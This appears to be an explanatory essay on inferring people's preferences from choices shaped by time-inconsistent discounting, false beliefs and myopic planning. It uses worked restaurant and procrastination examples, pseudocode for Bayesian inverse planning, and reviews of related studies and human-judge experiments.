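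If another donut shop is two steps away in a different direction, Beth goes there, since a donut after two steps is worth 0.83. Alice still sets out for the café. In this case Beth gives in sooner because of her foresight, but an onlooker could easily mistake this for a weaker will.

Raising the café's delayed utility from 20 to 21 changes these results. The café is then worth 1.70 beside the donut shop, just above the donut's 1.67, so Beth predicts that she will resist, takes the short road and does resist. The paper also allows for this case, in which the café is good enough that a sophisticated agent correctly expects to withstand the temptation. Alice and an agent with k = 0 also reach the café, so all three take the same path, although two of them discount hyperbolically. A bias affects behavior only when the options are close enough for discounting to change the choice.

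### Consistent agents who look inconsistent

Agents with consistent preferences can also behave like Alice or Beth. Ericson and Laibson distinguish inconsistent choices from inconsistent preferences. Someone whose preferences never change may eat ice cream today but choose kale for tomorrow, because resisting ice cream is unpleasant when it is within reach. In the donut example, suppose an agent that does not discount (k = 0) loses one unit of utility by walking past a donut shop. The short road to the café is then worth 9 and the detour 10, so the agent takes the detour, as Beth does.

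The borrowers in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) are a counterpart to Alice with time-consistent preferences. Their patience varies at random, and they may overestimate how likely they are to be patient later. Yet a limiting case of this model corresponds to the fully naive agent of the quasi-hyperbolic literature. Inferring hyperbolic discounting from Alice's behavior therefore requires an assumption about which kinds of agent are possible, and her route alone can't justify that assumption.

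Naive and sophisticated agents are easier to tell apart from each other, provided someone can vary their options. Freeman (2016), in *Revealing Sophistication and Naïveté from Procrastination*, considers a person who can't commit to a plan except by finishing the task. He proves that an extra opportunity to do the task can make a naive person finish later and a sophisticated person finish earlier, even though neither uses the extra opportunity.

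The procrastination example, still with k = 2, can show both effects. Suppose the agent can work only today or in three days. Working today is worth 0.33 and working in three days is worth 0.27, so both the naive and the sophisticated agent work today. If the agent can also work tomorrow, and that option is worth 0.45 today, the naive agent waits for it. The next day, working is worth 0.30 and waiting two more days is worth 0.33, so it waits again and finishes on the third day. The sophisticated agent foresees this and still works today.

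For the opposite effect, suppose the agent can work only today or in two days. The later date is worth 0.34, so both types wait for it. Now add the option of working in three days, which is worth only 0.27 from today's point of view. The sophisticated agent predicts that in two days it would put the work off again, so it works today, two days earlier than it would without the third option.

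## False beliefs and myopic planning in the program

Alice and Beth know where every restaurant is and whether it is open. Most people looking for dinner know less, and some of their beliefs are false. To model such people, the program has to let the agent plan from its beliefs instead of from the facts.

### Planning from a belief

When an agent doesn't know the state of the world, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent holds a belief, which gives a probability to each state the world might be in, and revises it after each observation. If p(s) is the probability it gives to state s, and p(o | s) is the probability of observing o in that state, then after observing o its belief becomes

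p(s | o) ∝ p(s) × p(o | s)

In the 2016 model, Evans and colleagues represent false beliefs by giving the agent a prior that may be badly wrong. The agent always updates this prior correctly, using Bayes' rule as the observer does. Suppose a diner is 90% sure that a noodle shop is open. From the corner its windows look dark, as they do 10% of the time when it is open and 80% of the time when it is closed. Open gets a weight of 0.09 and closed a weight of 0.08, so the diner is now 53% sure that the shop is open. A diner who had started at 50% would have dropped to 11%. Both reason correctly from the same evidence and disagree only because their priors differ.

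Lecture slides from MIT (2026) state a theorem that makes such problems easier to handle: an agent that knows its current belief can forget its earlier actions and observations, because they have no further bearing on what will happen. The functions `choose` and `worth` can therefore take a belief, b, where they used to take a state. With the latest observation already included in b, the expected utility of an action is

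EU(b, a, d) = E[U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + EU(b′, a′, d + 1)]

Here s is a state drawn from b, b′ is the agent's belief after it has taken action a and observed the result, and a′ is the action it then expects to take. In the program, this becomes:

```
worth(belief, action, d):
    return expectation of:
        state = sample(belief)
        now = U(state, action) / (1 + k*d)
        if this is the last action: return now
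        nextState  = result of taking action in state
        seen       = what the agent would observe in nextState
        nextBelief = update(belief, action, seen)
        nextAction = sample(choose(nextBelief, d + 1))  // naive
        // sophisticated: sample(choose(nextBelief, 0))
        return now + worth(nextBelief, nextAction, d + 1)

update(belief, action, seen):
    Infer the distribution of:
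        state = sample(belief)
        nextState = result of taking action in state
        condition(agent would observe seen in nextState)
        return nextState
```

The agent imagines what it might observe as well as what might happen, so it can value an action for the information it would bring. Neither function uses the real state. The code that moves the agent through the world does, but it passes the agent only observations, so a plan that is sensible given the agent's beliefs can still fail.

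A false belief can produce Beth's detour without temptation or any error in planning. Suppose her seven-step route to the café passes a noodle shop after four steps. A different diner, who doesn't discount at all, values noodles at 12 and the café at 10, and loses 0.1 for every step. The direct route to the café takes five steps and is worth 9.5. The detour is worth 11.6 if the noodle shop is open and 9.3 if it is closed and she walks on to the café. If she is 90% sure that the shop is open, the detour has an expected value of 11.37, so she takes it, finds the shop closed, and reaches the café by the same route as Beth.

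Checking takes so little effort that the detour is worthwhile if she thinks there is at least a 9% chance that the shop is open. If she is certain that it has closed, she takes the direct route however much she likes noodles.

False beliefs can also change how a bias affects behavior. With the numbers from the earlier example, the short road is worth 0.50 to Beth if the donut shop is open and 1.19 if it is closed, and the detour is worth 0.97. If she thinks the shop has less than about a 32% chance of being open, she takes the short road. When the shop turns out to be open, she eats the donut. Her path is then the same as Alice's, although she predicted her own weakness perfectly and was wrong only about the opening hours.

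Unlike temptation, a false belief should disappear once the agent has seen the truth. If a diner found the noodle shop closed on Monday and still walked there every evening that week, the behavior would need some other explanation, such as a bad memory or a hope that the shop had reopened. An agent whose prior gives the truth zero probability is an exception, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. If such an agent reached the closed door, `update` would have no runs to keep.

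An observer of such an agent has to infer what it believed at each step as well as what it wanted. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) formulates this as joint inference over a goal and a history of beliefs, then assumes that the agent's beliefs always match the world. This assumption makes the computation much easier, but it excludes false beliefs, such as the one in the closed noodle shop example.

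### Separating goals from false beliefs

The diner was wrong about one fact, but people can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. If a remote control is mislabeled so that its "left" button moves a robot down, a user who wants the robot to go left will keep sending it down. An observer who assumes that the user understands the controls will conclude that the user wants the robot to go down.

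In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) dealt with false beliefs in two stages. They first recorded people doing tasks with known goals and looked for the rules under which their actions would have been nearly optimal. They then used those rules, instead of the real ones, to interpret the same people's actions when the goal was unknown.

The first stage needs several tasks, because with only one, an observer could explain any behavior by supposing that the user thinks every button leads straight to the target. It also helps to limit how strange the user's beliefs can be. In some versions, Reddy and colleagues required every result the user expects to be one that some action could really produce from the same position.

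They tested the method on simulated users before trying it on people. One user moved around a 7×7 grid with the four directions scrambled. The method recovered the scrambling more accurately as the number of tasks increased, and it did much better when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square. Another user steered a moving dot without realizing that it had momentum, so the user kept overshooting the target and coming back. From these failures, the method correctly inferred that the user believed the dot had no momentum.

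In the simulations, a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that assumed the user knew the real rules failed to recover the rewards of a user with scrambled directions. The same algorithm recovered them accurately when it was given the rules as the user believed them to be. Another algorithm, which tried to learn the rewards and the beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but far worse than the two-stage method.

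Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and seemed to be underestimating gravity. The rules of a slower game, with weaker forces, best explained their play. The researchers used these rules to build an assistant. When a player pressed a key, the assistant worked out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would take it there in the real game. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement that their intended actions had been carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

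This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that the players had false beliefs. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped someone who understood the physics perfectly but had slow reactions. The method is limited to fairly simple beliefs, since the researchers never used more than seven parameters to describe them in tasks with continuous motion.

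*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) examines evidence from people's comparisons rather than their actions. A system shows a person two short clips of a robot and asks which is better. Developers often train AI systems on such comparisons, and to learn from them a system needs some assumption about how people choose.

The simplest assumption, that people judge a clip by adding up the rewards within it, seems wrong because most people would also consider what happens next. Suppose the robot should reach some treasure quickly and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A has a total reward of −1 and ends in a dead end at the left edge of the grid. Clip B has a total reward of −2 but brings the robot closer to the treasure. People who only added up the rewards would always prefer A.

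A second assumption is that people judge how good each action was compared with the best one available. This takes the future into account, but it leads to wrong inferences when someone has a false belief. A person might think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, next to the treasure. That person prefers clip A. A system that knows the grid doesn't wrap, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that something valuable is at the left edge.

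Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its rewards plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The reward r counts for every state the clip passes through, while the estimate V counts only for the state where it stops. This difference lets the system tell goals from beliefs. If someone likes clips that end at the left edge, but is indifferent between clips that pass through it and similar clips that don't, they see the edge as a means to a goal rather than a goal itself.

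They prove that this works in general under two conditions. First, a single reward function must describe how the person ranks complete futures. Second, the person must compare clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of the world, which can be false. Then, if r and V reproduce all of the person's choices between clips, r ranks complete futures as the person does. The first condition excludes people like Alice, whose ranking of the donut and the café depends on where she is standing.

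To test the method, they simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5×5 grid. One of them believed that the grid wrapped around. The system learned the same rewards from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce its error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, especially since the simulated people chose by exactly the rule the system assumed. Learning was faster when the two clips ended on the same square, because V then cancels out.

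Both methods depend on extra data. Reddy and colleagues need tasks with known goals, and Marklund and Van Roy need thousands of comparisons. The 2016 model has only a few walks around a grid, so it relies much more on the observer's prior.

### Looking only a short way ahead

Reddy and colleagues mention another possible explanation for their results, which is that a player may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too long to work through. Planning from beliefs can also take too long. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, an agent looking ten steps ahead has more than a million possible futures to consider. Storing intermediate results reduces the work, but in many problems not by enough. The textbook describes two shortcuts it calls myopic, each of which limits the delay d.

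A reward-myopic agent plans as if time ended after C_g steps. With C_g = 1 it considers only the immediate reward, and with C_g = 5 it considers rewards at delays 0 to 4. It plans again after each action, and this imagined end moves one step later. In the program, `worth` returns 0 once the delay d reaches C_g.

Suppose climbing a hill takes four steps, each with a utility of −1, and the view from the top gives a utility of 10 one step later. An agent with C_g = 5 climbs the hill. An agent with C_g = 4 counts the four steps but not the view, so it stays at the bottom however much the view is worth. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives the delayed view less weight but still counts it, so given a single chance to set out, it would climb if the view were worth more than about 10.4.

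Reward-myopia also can't explain why Alice turns off into the donut shop. A reward-myopic agent gives full weight to everything within the limit. If it can count the whole value of the café when it sets out, it can still do so beside the donut shop, because the café is closer by then. Such an agent changes its plans only when something new comes within the limit, whereas Alice knew about both places all along.

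An update-myopic agent counts every future reward, however distant, but assumes that it will stop learning after C_m steps. It plans with this version of the belief update:

b′(s′) ∝ I(s′, a, o, d) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum therefore gives the probability of ending up in s′, before the agent has looked around. When d is less than C_m, the factor I is the probability of observing o in state s′, as in an ordinary update. Once d reaches C_m, I is 1 for every state, so the observation drops out. The imagined later self still knows where its own steps have taken it, but learns nothing from what it sees there. In the program, only one line of `worth` changes:

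```
nextBelief = if d < C_m: update(belief, action, seen)
             otherwise:  update without the condition line
```

The limit applies only to steps the agent imagines while planning. When the agent takes a real step, d resets to 0 and the agent learns from whatever it observes.

Both myopic agents therefore make wrong predictions about themselves, as the naive discounter does, but about different things:

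| Agent | What it expects of its later self | What its later self does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | Values outcomes as it does today | Gives full weight to whatever is now immediate |
| Reward-myopic | Plans up to the same end point | Plans further, because the end point has moved |
| Update-myopic | Stops learning after C_m steps | Keeps learning |

Sophistication would help the discounter, but it would defeat the purpose of myopia, which is to save computation. To predict correctly what it will do next, a reward-myopic agent would have to look one step past its limit, because its next self will look that far. To predict that self's predictions, it would have to look two steps past the limit, and so on to the real end of the problem.

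### Where myopia matters

How much these shortcuts reduce an agent's reward depends on the problem. Researchers call a repeated choice between options of unknown payoff a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Suppose a diner has ten dinners left in a town. One restaurant is worth 3 a night, and a new one is worth either 5 or 0 a night, with equal probability. If the diner tries the new one first and it is good, the diner keeps going there and gets 50 in total. If it is bad, the diner gets nothing that night and 27 from nine dinners at the first restaurant. The average is 38.5, compared with 30 for never trying the new one.

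A reward-myopic diner with C_g = 1 compares 2.5 for the new restaurant with 3 for the familiar one, and eats at the familiar one every night. With C_g = 2, the diner compares 6.5 with 6 and tries the new one. An update-myopic diner with C_m = 1 expects to learn from the first visit and use that knowledge for the remaining nine nights. Because one visit reveals all there is to learn about the new restaurant, this diner also calculates a value of 38.5 and chooses as well as a perfect planner.

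One good meal at a new restaurant isn't always enough to change a diner's decision. Suppose the new restaurant serves a good meal either 70% or 30% of the time, with equal probability, and the familiar one does so 62% of the time. After one good meal at the new place, the chance of another is 58%, which is still below 62%. After two, it is 64%. An update-myopic diner with C_m = 1 sees no point in going, because no single meal could change the decision. A perfect planner would go if there were enough dinners ahead.

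The textbook reports that update-myopia performs well on bandits in general. In its demonstration, the two agents score similarly over ten runs of a five-trial problem, but this is not a hard test because both start out believing that the better option is more promising. Reward-myopia can also do well if the agent is noisy, because the noise makes it try options it would never choose deliberately. In a 100-trial example with C_g = 1 and α = 10, such an agent's average reward comes close to that of one that knew the better option from the start.

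People seem to do something similar to myopic updating. *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning* compared several models with people's choices in a bandit task. The best-fitting model combined a form of Bayesian learning that gradually forgets with Knowledge Gradient, a partly myopic rule that treats the next choice as the last chance to learn. The agents in the program never forget, so `update` would need another change to match these subjects.

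Bandit problems suit an update-myopic agent because it can investigate any option immediately. In the textbook's Restaurant Search problem, the agent has to walk to a restaurant before it can investigate it. The agent is looking for dinner in a foreign city without a phone, and can judge an unfamiliar restaurant only by seeing from right outside how busy it is. Restaurant A has a known quality of 3, while B and C could be anything from 0 to 5. D and E are near each other, some distance away. One of them is a 5 and the other a 0, but the agent doesn't know which.

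A perfect planner walks to D and E, looks inside and eats at the good one. Each step reduces utility by only 0.01, so a meal worth 5 instead of 3 justifies up to 200 extra steps. An update-myopic agent with a small C_m has the same knowledge of D and E and does not discount a meal there. But it expects that it still won't know which one is good when it arrives, so it values each at 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. It therefore goes to A or looks into one of the nearer restaurants, and an observer who assumed perfect planning could easily overestimate how much it likes A.

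The agent would walk the distance to D if it knew that D was the good one, whereas a reward-myopic agent with a small C_g would not. It can also learn from what it observes. If an errand happened to take it past D, it would look through the window, work out that D was the good one, and eat there.

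## Recovering utilities by running the program backwards

A diner who ignores two unexplored restaurants and eats at restaurant A may love A, or may plan only a short way ahead. To judge how likely each explanation is, an observer has to assign a probability to every combination of values, beliefs and biases. The earlier version of `explain` sampled only a utility function, but the full version also has to sample the agent's beliefs and biases.

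### The posterior over agents

In the chapter *Joint inference of biases and preferences I*, which Hugging Face reproduces, the textbook describes an agent by six parameters:

θ = (U, α, b₀, k, ν, C)

U is the utility function, α the noise parameter, b₀ the agent's initial belief, and k the steepness of its discounting. ν indicates whether the agent is naive or sophisticated, and C is its planning bound, either C_g or C_m. An ideal planner is the special case with k = 0 and no planning bound.

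Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each agent after the observer has seen the record:

P(θ | record) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, U, α, k, ν, C)

Here aᵢ is the agent's action at step i, and sᵢ and bᵢ are its state and belief at that step. The sign ∏ means that the observer multiplies the probabilities of the recorded actions, each given by the softmax rule. The observer can multiply them because, for a given θ, the past affects the agent's next choice only through its current state and belief.

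The observer can't see the agent's beliefs but can compute them. Each candidate agent has a specific starting belief and updates it by Bayes' rule, so the observer applies the same updates. For example, when the diner is outside the dark noodle shop, the observer evaluates the next step using a belief of 53% or 11%, depending on the candidate's starting belief. This requires the observer to know what the agent saw, and the textbook's version includes the agent's observations in the record.

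```
explain(record):
    Infer the distribution of:
        theta  = sample(prior over agents)
        belief = theta's starting belief
        for each (action, seen) in record:
            p = probability that choose(belief, 0), run with theta, gives action
            factor(log(p))
            belief = update(belief, action, seen)
        return theta
```

The delay d is missing from the formula, even though naive and myopic agents use it in all their planning. An agent always acts at delay 0, and larger delays occur only in the futures it imagines. If someone plans on Monday to work on Tuesday and then waits on both days, the record contains two waits, each chosen at delay 0. The observer never sees the plan, but simulates it for each candidate agent to calculate how likely that agent was to wait.

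The observer often wants to know only the utilities. The probability of a particular U is the total probability of all the agents that have it, whatever their biases. A utility function can therefore have a high probability because one kind of agent with that function fits the record closely, or because many kinds fit it moderately well.

### Three people and a deadline

A small example shows the effect of adding a biased agent to the list. Someone has nine days to finish a task, and the observer considers three equally likely kinds of person. The first is consistent, cares about the task, and waits on 10% of days. The second is consistent, doesn't care, and waits on 95%. The third is a naive discounter who cares but waits on 90%. If the task is undone on the final day, their chances of doing it are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.9, respectively.

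| Seen so far | Consistent, cares | Consistent, doesn't care | Naive, cares | Chance of work on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| One wait | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Four waits | under 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Eight waits | under 0.001 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Eight waits, then work | under 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.92 | |

The first wait nearly rules out the consistent person who cares. After that the probabilities change slowly, because the other two kinds wait almost equally often. Eight waits have a probability of 0.95⁸, or 0.66, for the person who doesn't care, and 0.9⁸, or 0.43, for the naive one. The probability that the person is naive is therefore 0.43/(0.66 + 0.43), or 0.39. The last day is far more informative, because the two kinds' probabilities for that day's action differ by a factor of 18.

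Suppose the observer had not considered that the person might be naive. After eight waits, the observer would be almost certain that the person didn't care, and would give last-day work a probability of 0.05. If the person then did the work, the observer would treat it as a one-in-twenty slip, and the odds would still be more than three million to one against caring. From the same record, an observer who does consider naivety is 92% sure that the person cares.

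Statisticians call this pattern explaining away. Indifference and naivety can each account for the waiting, so evidence for one makes the other less necessary. Showing this properly requires adding a fourth person to the example, who is naive and doesn't care, and who behaves like the consistent person who doesn't care. If all four kinds are equally likely at the start, eight waits leave a 25% chance that the person cares. That chance rises to 39% if the observer separately learns that the person is naive, and falls almost to zero if the observer learns that the person is consistent.

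Adding the fourth person also changes the earlier answers. The chance that someone who has waited eight times does the work on the last day falls from 0.38 to 0.26, and the probability that someone who does the work cares about it falls from 0.92 to 0.85. The list of candidates is part of the prior, and a short record doesn't contain enough evidence to outweigh it.

### Checking every agent on a grid

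Real parameters are continuous, so the observer can't list every possible agent. In the 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues gave each parameter an independent uniform prior over a bounded range. They replaced each range with a grid of values and had the program go through every combination. This method, called enumeration, gives the exact posterior for the agents on the grid. Dynamic programming, which stores intermediate results for reuse, keeps the computation manageable in small problems, but each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations.

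The textbook's run on the Procrastination Problem uses a grid small enough to examine by hand. The nine days and the costs are the same as in the earlier procrastination example. The observer knows the number of days and the costs but not the reward, which could be 0.5 or any whole number from 2 to 8. The noise parameter α could be 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, and k could be 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. All the discounters are naive. That makes 200 possible agents, of which 40 have k = 0.

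In the record, the agent waits eight times and then works on the last possible day. The textbook compares an observer who considers only the 40 consistent agents with one who considers all 200, including those that discount. Just before the last day, the first observer gives last-minute work a probability of 0.005 and the second gives it about 0.2, which would probably still seem low to anyone who has worked with students.

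The reasons for both numbers are easiest to see for agents with almost no noise. They behave as follows, depending on k and the reward:

| k | Rewards for which it works on day one | Rewards for which it waits, then works on day nine | Rewards for which it never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 to 8 | none | 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 4 | 0.5, 2, 3 |
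| 4 | none | 6, 7, 8 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The first wait eliminates the 24 combinations in the "day one" column. The other 16 all predict eight waits, so the next seven waits don't distinguish between them. In four of the 16, the agent works at the last minute, which gives last-minute work a probability of 0.25, and including noisier agents lowers this to about 0.2. The observer who assumes consistency has only the top row, where only a reward of 0.5 fits the waiting. An agent with that reward would never work, so the probability of 0.005 comes entirely from very noisy agents.

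When the person does the work after all, only the four combinations in the middle column remain among the low-noise agents. Their average reward is about 6.3, compared with about 3 for the 16 that remained the day before. The observer who allows for discounting therefore concludes that the person cared a good deal about the task and discounts steeply. According to the textbook, this observer's estimate of the noise hardly changes.

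No consistent agent with low noise would wait eight times and then work, so the observer who assumes consistency moves nearly all the probability to α = 0.1 and α = 1. The textbook reports that this observer suddenly infers extreme noise and a reward well above the cost of the work. The inferred reward is about 4.8, but the grid's average was already 4.4 before the observer saw anything. An agent this noisy chooses almost at random, so its choices are very weak evidence of what it values, and the observer has mostly gone back to the prior.

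The two observers would also give different advice about the next task. If the person really is that noisy, the day they work is largely random, and an earlier deadline would barely change how carefully they choose. If the person is a naive discounter, an earlier deadline would get the work done sooner, because they work when they can no longer wait.

These results depend partly on the grid. Four of its five values of k are above zero, so the observer who allows for discounting starts out 80% sure that the agent discounts. A more skeptical observer might give k = 0 half of the prior and divide the rest equally. Among low-noise agents, this would lower the chance of last-minute work after eight waits from 25% to 21%, still far above 0.005. The grid's upper limits also matter, since no record could lead this observer to infer a reward above 8.

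The utilities inferred in this run also can't be checked against true ones, because the textbook uses a hand-written sequence of waits and work, meant as an example of typical human behavior, rather than one generated by an agent with a known reward. The comparison shows that the two observers reach very different conclusions and that one observer's conclusions are more believable. Testing whether the method finds true utilities would require many simulated agents with known parameters, or people whose values had been measured in another way.

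### Broken promises

In the Procrastination Problem, the person eventually does the work. The slides by Evans and colleagues include a page from their companion workshop paper about someone who never does. In this example, a friend will submit a paper in eight days, and you can promise to send comments promptly. Writing the comments lowers your utility by one unit, and afterwards you receive a benefit R every day until the submission. Each day the promise is outstanding lowers your utility slightly. The observer sees you make the promise at once and then do nothing for the remaining seven days.

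Promising to do the work and then not doing it is worse for you than never having promised. A consistent agent without noise would either promise and do the work promptly or not promise at all. A naive discounter may promise sincerely and then put the work off every day.

An observer who assumes consistency and one who allows for naive discounting both infer that R is low. That seems reasonable, since seven days of inaction suggest that helping this friend wasn't very important to you. But the observer who allows for discounting infers a higher R than the other does, because steep discounting explains some of the inaction. The promise distinguishes this record from simple indifference. Only a naive discounter has a good reason to make the promise and then break it, so the observer who assumes consistency also has to infer high noise to account for it.

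According to the Future of Life Institute's page on the grant, the workshop paper showed that the same approach can accommodate other biases and cognitive bounds. One of its agents estimates the value of an action by imagining a limited number of possible outcomes. For example, John, a hiker, can climb a short peak or a more spectacular tall one that carries a small risk of disaster. If the risk is 1% and John imagines ten climbs of the tall peak, there is a 90% chance that none ends in disaster. If he then chooses the tall peak, an observer who assumes he weighed the risk correctly has to conclude that he values the view enough to justify it, while one who allows for limited imagination can also explain the choice by supposing that he never imagined the disaster.

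### Why someone never tries the champagne

Myopic planning leads to a similar ambiguity when people stay with what they know. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The first always gives chocolate. The second gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent thinks there is a 30% chance it gives champagne. The agent values champagne at 20 and nothing at 0, and it makes almost no errors. It chooses chocolate on the first trial. The observer knows all this and wants to infer how much the agent likes chocolate.

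If the agent plans perfectly, the answer depends on how many trials it has. Trying the second option costs it at most one chocolate, whereas a discovery of champagne would benefit it on every later trial. Let c be the utility of chocolate and N the number of trials. Trying the second option first has an expected value of 6N + 0.7c(N − 1), and staying with chocolate is worth cN. The agent should therefore experiment unless c is above

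60N/(3N + 7)

That threshold is about 9.2 with two trials and about 15.9 with nine. The textbook's prior allows every whole number from 0 to 19, plus 25, with an average of 10.2. An observer who assumes perfect planning infers an average of 15.5 from the single choice with two trials, and 19 with nine. With nine trials, the observer thinks the agent likes chocolate nearly as much as champagne.

Suppose the agent might be reward-myopic. The textbook gives a 40% prior probability to C_g = 1 and divides the rest among 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. An agent with C_g = 1 compares the utility of one chocolate, c, with an expected 6 from the other option, so it chooses chocolate whenever c is above 6, however many trials remain. An observer who allows for this possibility infers an average c of 14.6 with two trials and 15.0 with nine.

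| | Two trials | Nine trials |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred utility of chocolate, assuming perfect planning | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Inferred utility of chocolate, allowing for myopia | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Inferred average C_g, allowing for myopia | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The textbook also reports that the two estimates of chocolate's utility move apart as the number of trials grows, and that the inferred C_g falls slightly. Allowing for myopia matters more when there are more trials, because failing to experiment is then a bigger mistake.

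Other parts of θ could explain the same choice. The observer in this run knows that the agent gives champagne a 30% chance. If the agent thought the chance was only 10%, then with nine trials a perfect planner would stay with chocolate whenever c was above 10, rather than 15.9. An observer who didn't know the agent's belief would have to consider pessimism as well as greed.

The textbook also asks readers to replace the myopic agent with a hyperbolic discounter. Suppose the agent is naive, with k = 1, nine trials ahead and a chocolate utility of 10. Trying the second option now is worth 29.8, trying it tomorrow 30.3, and never trying it 28.3. The agent therefore plans to try it tomorrow, and it makes the same plan for the next few days, until too few trials remain for the experiment to be worthwhile. It never tries the second option, so it behaves like someone with no curiosity.

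### What the restaurant walks reveal

The founding paper applies the method to the routes that Alice and Beth took. The observer infers each restaurant's immediate and delayed utilities along with the other unknowns.

Alice set out for the Vegetarian Cafe but turned into a donut shop on the way. Evans and colleagues assume that she knows what is open and that both donut shops are equally good. The main explanations left in their program are that she is naive or that her choices are very noisy. If she is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than a donut, or she would not have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have resisted the donut.

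The numbers from the earlier example show how narrow this range can be. A donut has a utility of 10 at first and −10 later, while the cafe has −10 at first and an unknown utility later. With k = 1, the unknown utility must be above 17.5, or a naive agent would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, two steps away. It must also be below 20.8, or the agent would have walked past the second shop. Before discounting, the cafe's total utility is therefore between 7.5 and 10.8 higher than a donut's. An observer who assumed consistent planning would have no such lower limit, and might infer that Alice preferred donuts and walked to the farther shop by mistake.

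A narrow range is also a weakness, because an explanation that works for only a few values of the utilities receives little prior probability under a uniform prior over the whole grid. Naivety therefore has to fit the route much better than its rivals to end up more probable than they are, and a single walk may not provide enough evidence.

Beth's long way round tells the observer about the relation between her utilities and her discounting. If the cafe had little value for her, she would go to a donut shop whatever her k. If it had a very high value compared with k, she could safely take the short road. Evans and colleagues find that her route is most probable when the two are in balance. The same illustrative distances, with the seven-step detour, give these ranges for a sophisticated agent:

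| k | Delayed utility of the cafe that fits the detour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.1 to 17.0 |
| 1 | 18.8 to 20.8 |
| 2 | 21.0 to 24.9 |

From Beth's walk, the observer learns that a higher k goes with a greater liking for the cafe, even if neither value is known. The two were independent in the prior. A later measurement of her discounting would now also narrow down how much she likes the cafe. Watching her take the same detour again would help much less, since all three rows of the table predict it. Skalse and Abate count this kind of ambiguity among the central difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning.

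In the paper's next example, the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, and the observer doesn't know whether she knew. She may have taken the detour for the noodles, like the diner in the earlier example. If she strongly believed the shop was open, her route is most probable when she values noodles highly. If she didn't believe it was open, her route gives the observer no evidence about how much she likes noodles.

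That diner values the cafe at 10, and the less sure she is that the noodle shop is open, the more she must value noodles to take the detour. If she is 90% sure, noodles must be worth more than about 9.9. At 10%, they must be worth more than 11.7, and at 1%, more than 29.7. An observer who sees her take the detour can therefore infer something about how much she likes noodles, even though she never eats any. In their slides, Evans and colleagues plot this posterior for beliefs ranging from below 1% to complete certainty.

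The last example combines three walks by the same person, who eats at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once. Evans and colleagues report that their program infers a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that the person prefers the cafe. A softmax observer who only counted the visits would instead give a probability of 73% that the person prefers donuts, assuming α = 1 and a utility difference of one unit either way.

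The difference comes from the second walk, in which the person takes Beth's long detour to the cafe. A sophisticated discounter who prefers the cafe has a reason to take that route, and can also give in to a donut when there is no good way to avoid it. A consistent person who prefers donuts has no reason to take the detour, so an observer who assumes consistency has to treat the second walk as noise, and predicts future choices much less definitely.

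A preference for donuts remains fairly plausible in the full model because high noise is plausible. For someone who prefers donuts by one unit, a single visit to the cafe is about 40 times as likely with α = 1 (more noise) as with α = 5 (less noise). When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise, the probability that the person prefers the cafe rose above 0.59.

The result of 0.59 is only slightly better than a coin toss, too weak to act on with much confidence. Still, it is striking that the program favors the less frequent choice at all. There is no way to check whether it is right, because the diner is fictional and has no real preferences. Evans and colleagues instead asked whether people who saw the same walks would reach the same conclusion.

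## How human judges explained the same choices

If people make the program's inferences every day, they should explain the same walks in ways similar to the program's. Evans and colleagues tested this in three experiments, asking subjects what the walker wanted or why the walker took a particular route. According to Kumar, they recruited hundreds of people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

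### Choosing among explanations

Experiment 1 had 120 subjects. One group judged Alice's route, which ends at the donut shop, and the other judged Beth's detour. Subjects knew the walker was well informed about the restaurants, and they had already seen the same person take an efficient route to the Vegetarian Cafe twice. They then scored each of four explanations from 1 to 3.

The explanations for Alice were that the donuts tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the cafe was too far away. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she liked a long walk, and that she wanted to try the noodle shop. Subjects gave the highest scores to temptation for Alice and to avoiding temptation for Beth.

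The result for Beth is more impressive because she never goes near a donut. To attribute her detour to temptation, a subject has to notice the shop she didn't pass, work out what she would have done there, and suppose that she predicted this too. The sophisticated agent makes the same prediction about itself. According to *Everything everywhere all at once* (2025), an article on public beliefs about self-control, psychologists have also come to count strategies like Beth's as self-control, not only effortful resistance.

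Subjects didn't have to think of temptation themselves, since it was on the list. The list came from a pilot study in which Evans and colleagues showed people the same maps and asked for explanations in their own words. The four options were among the most common answers.

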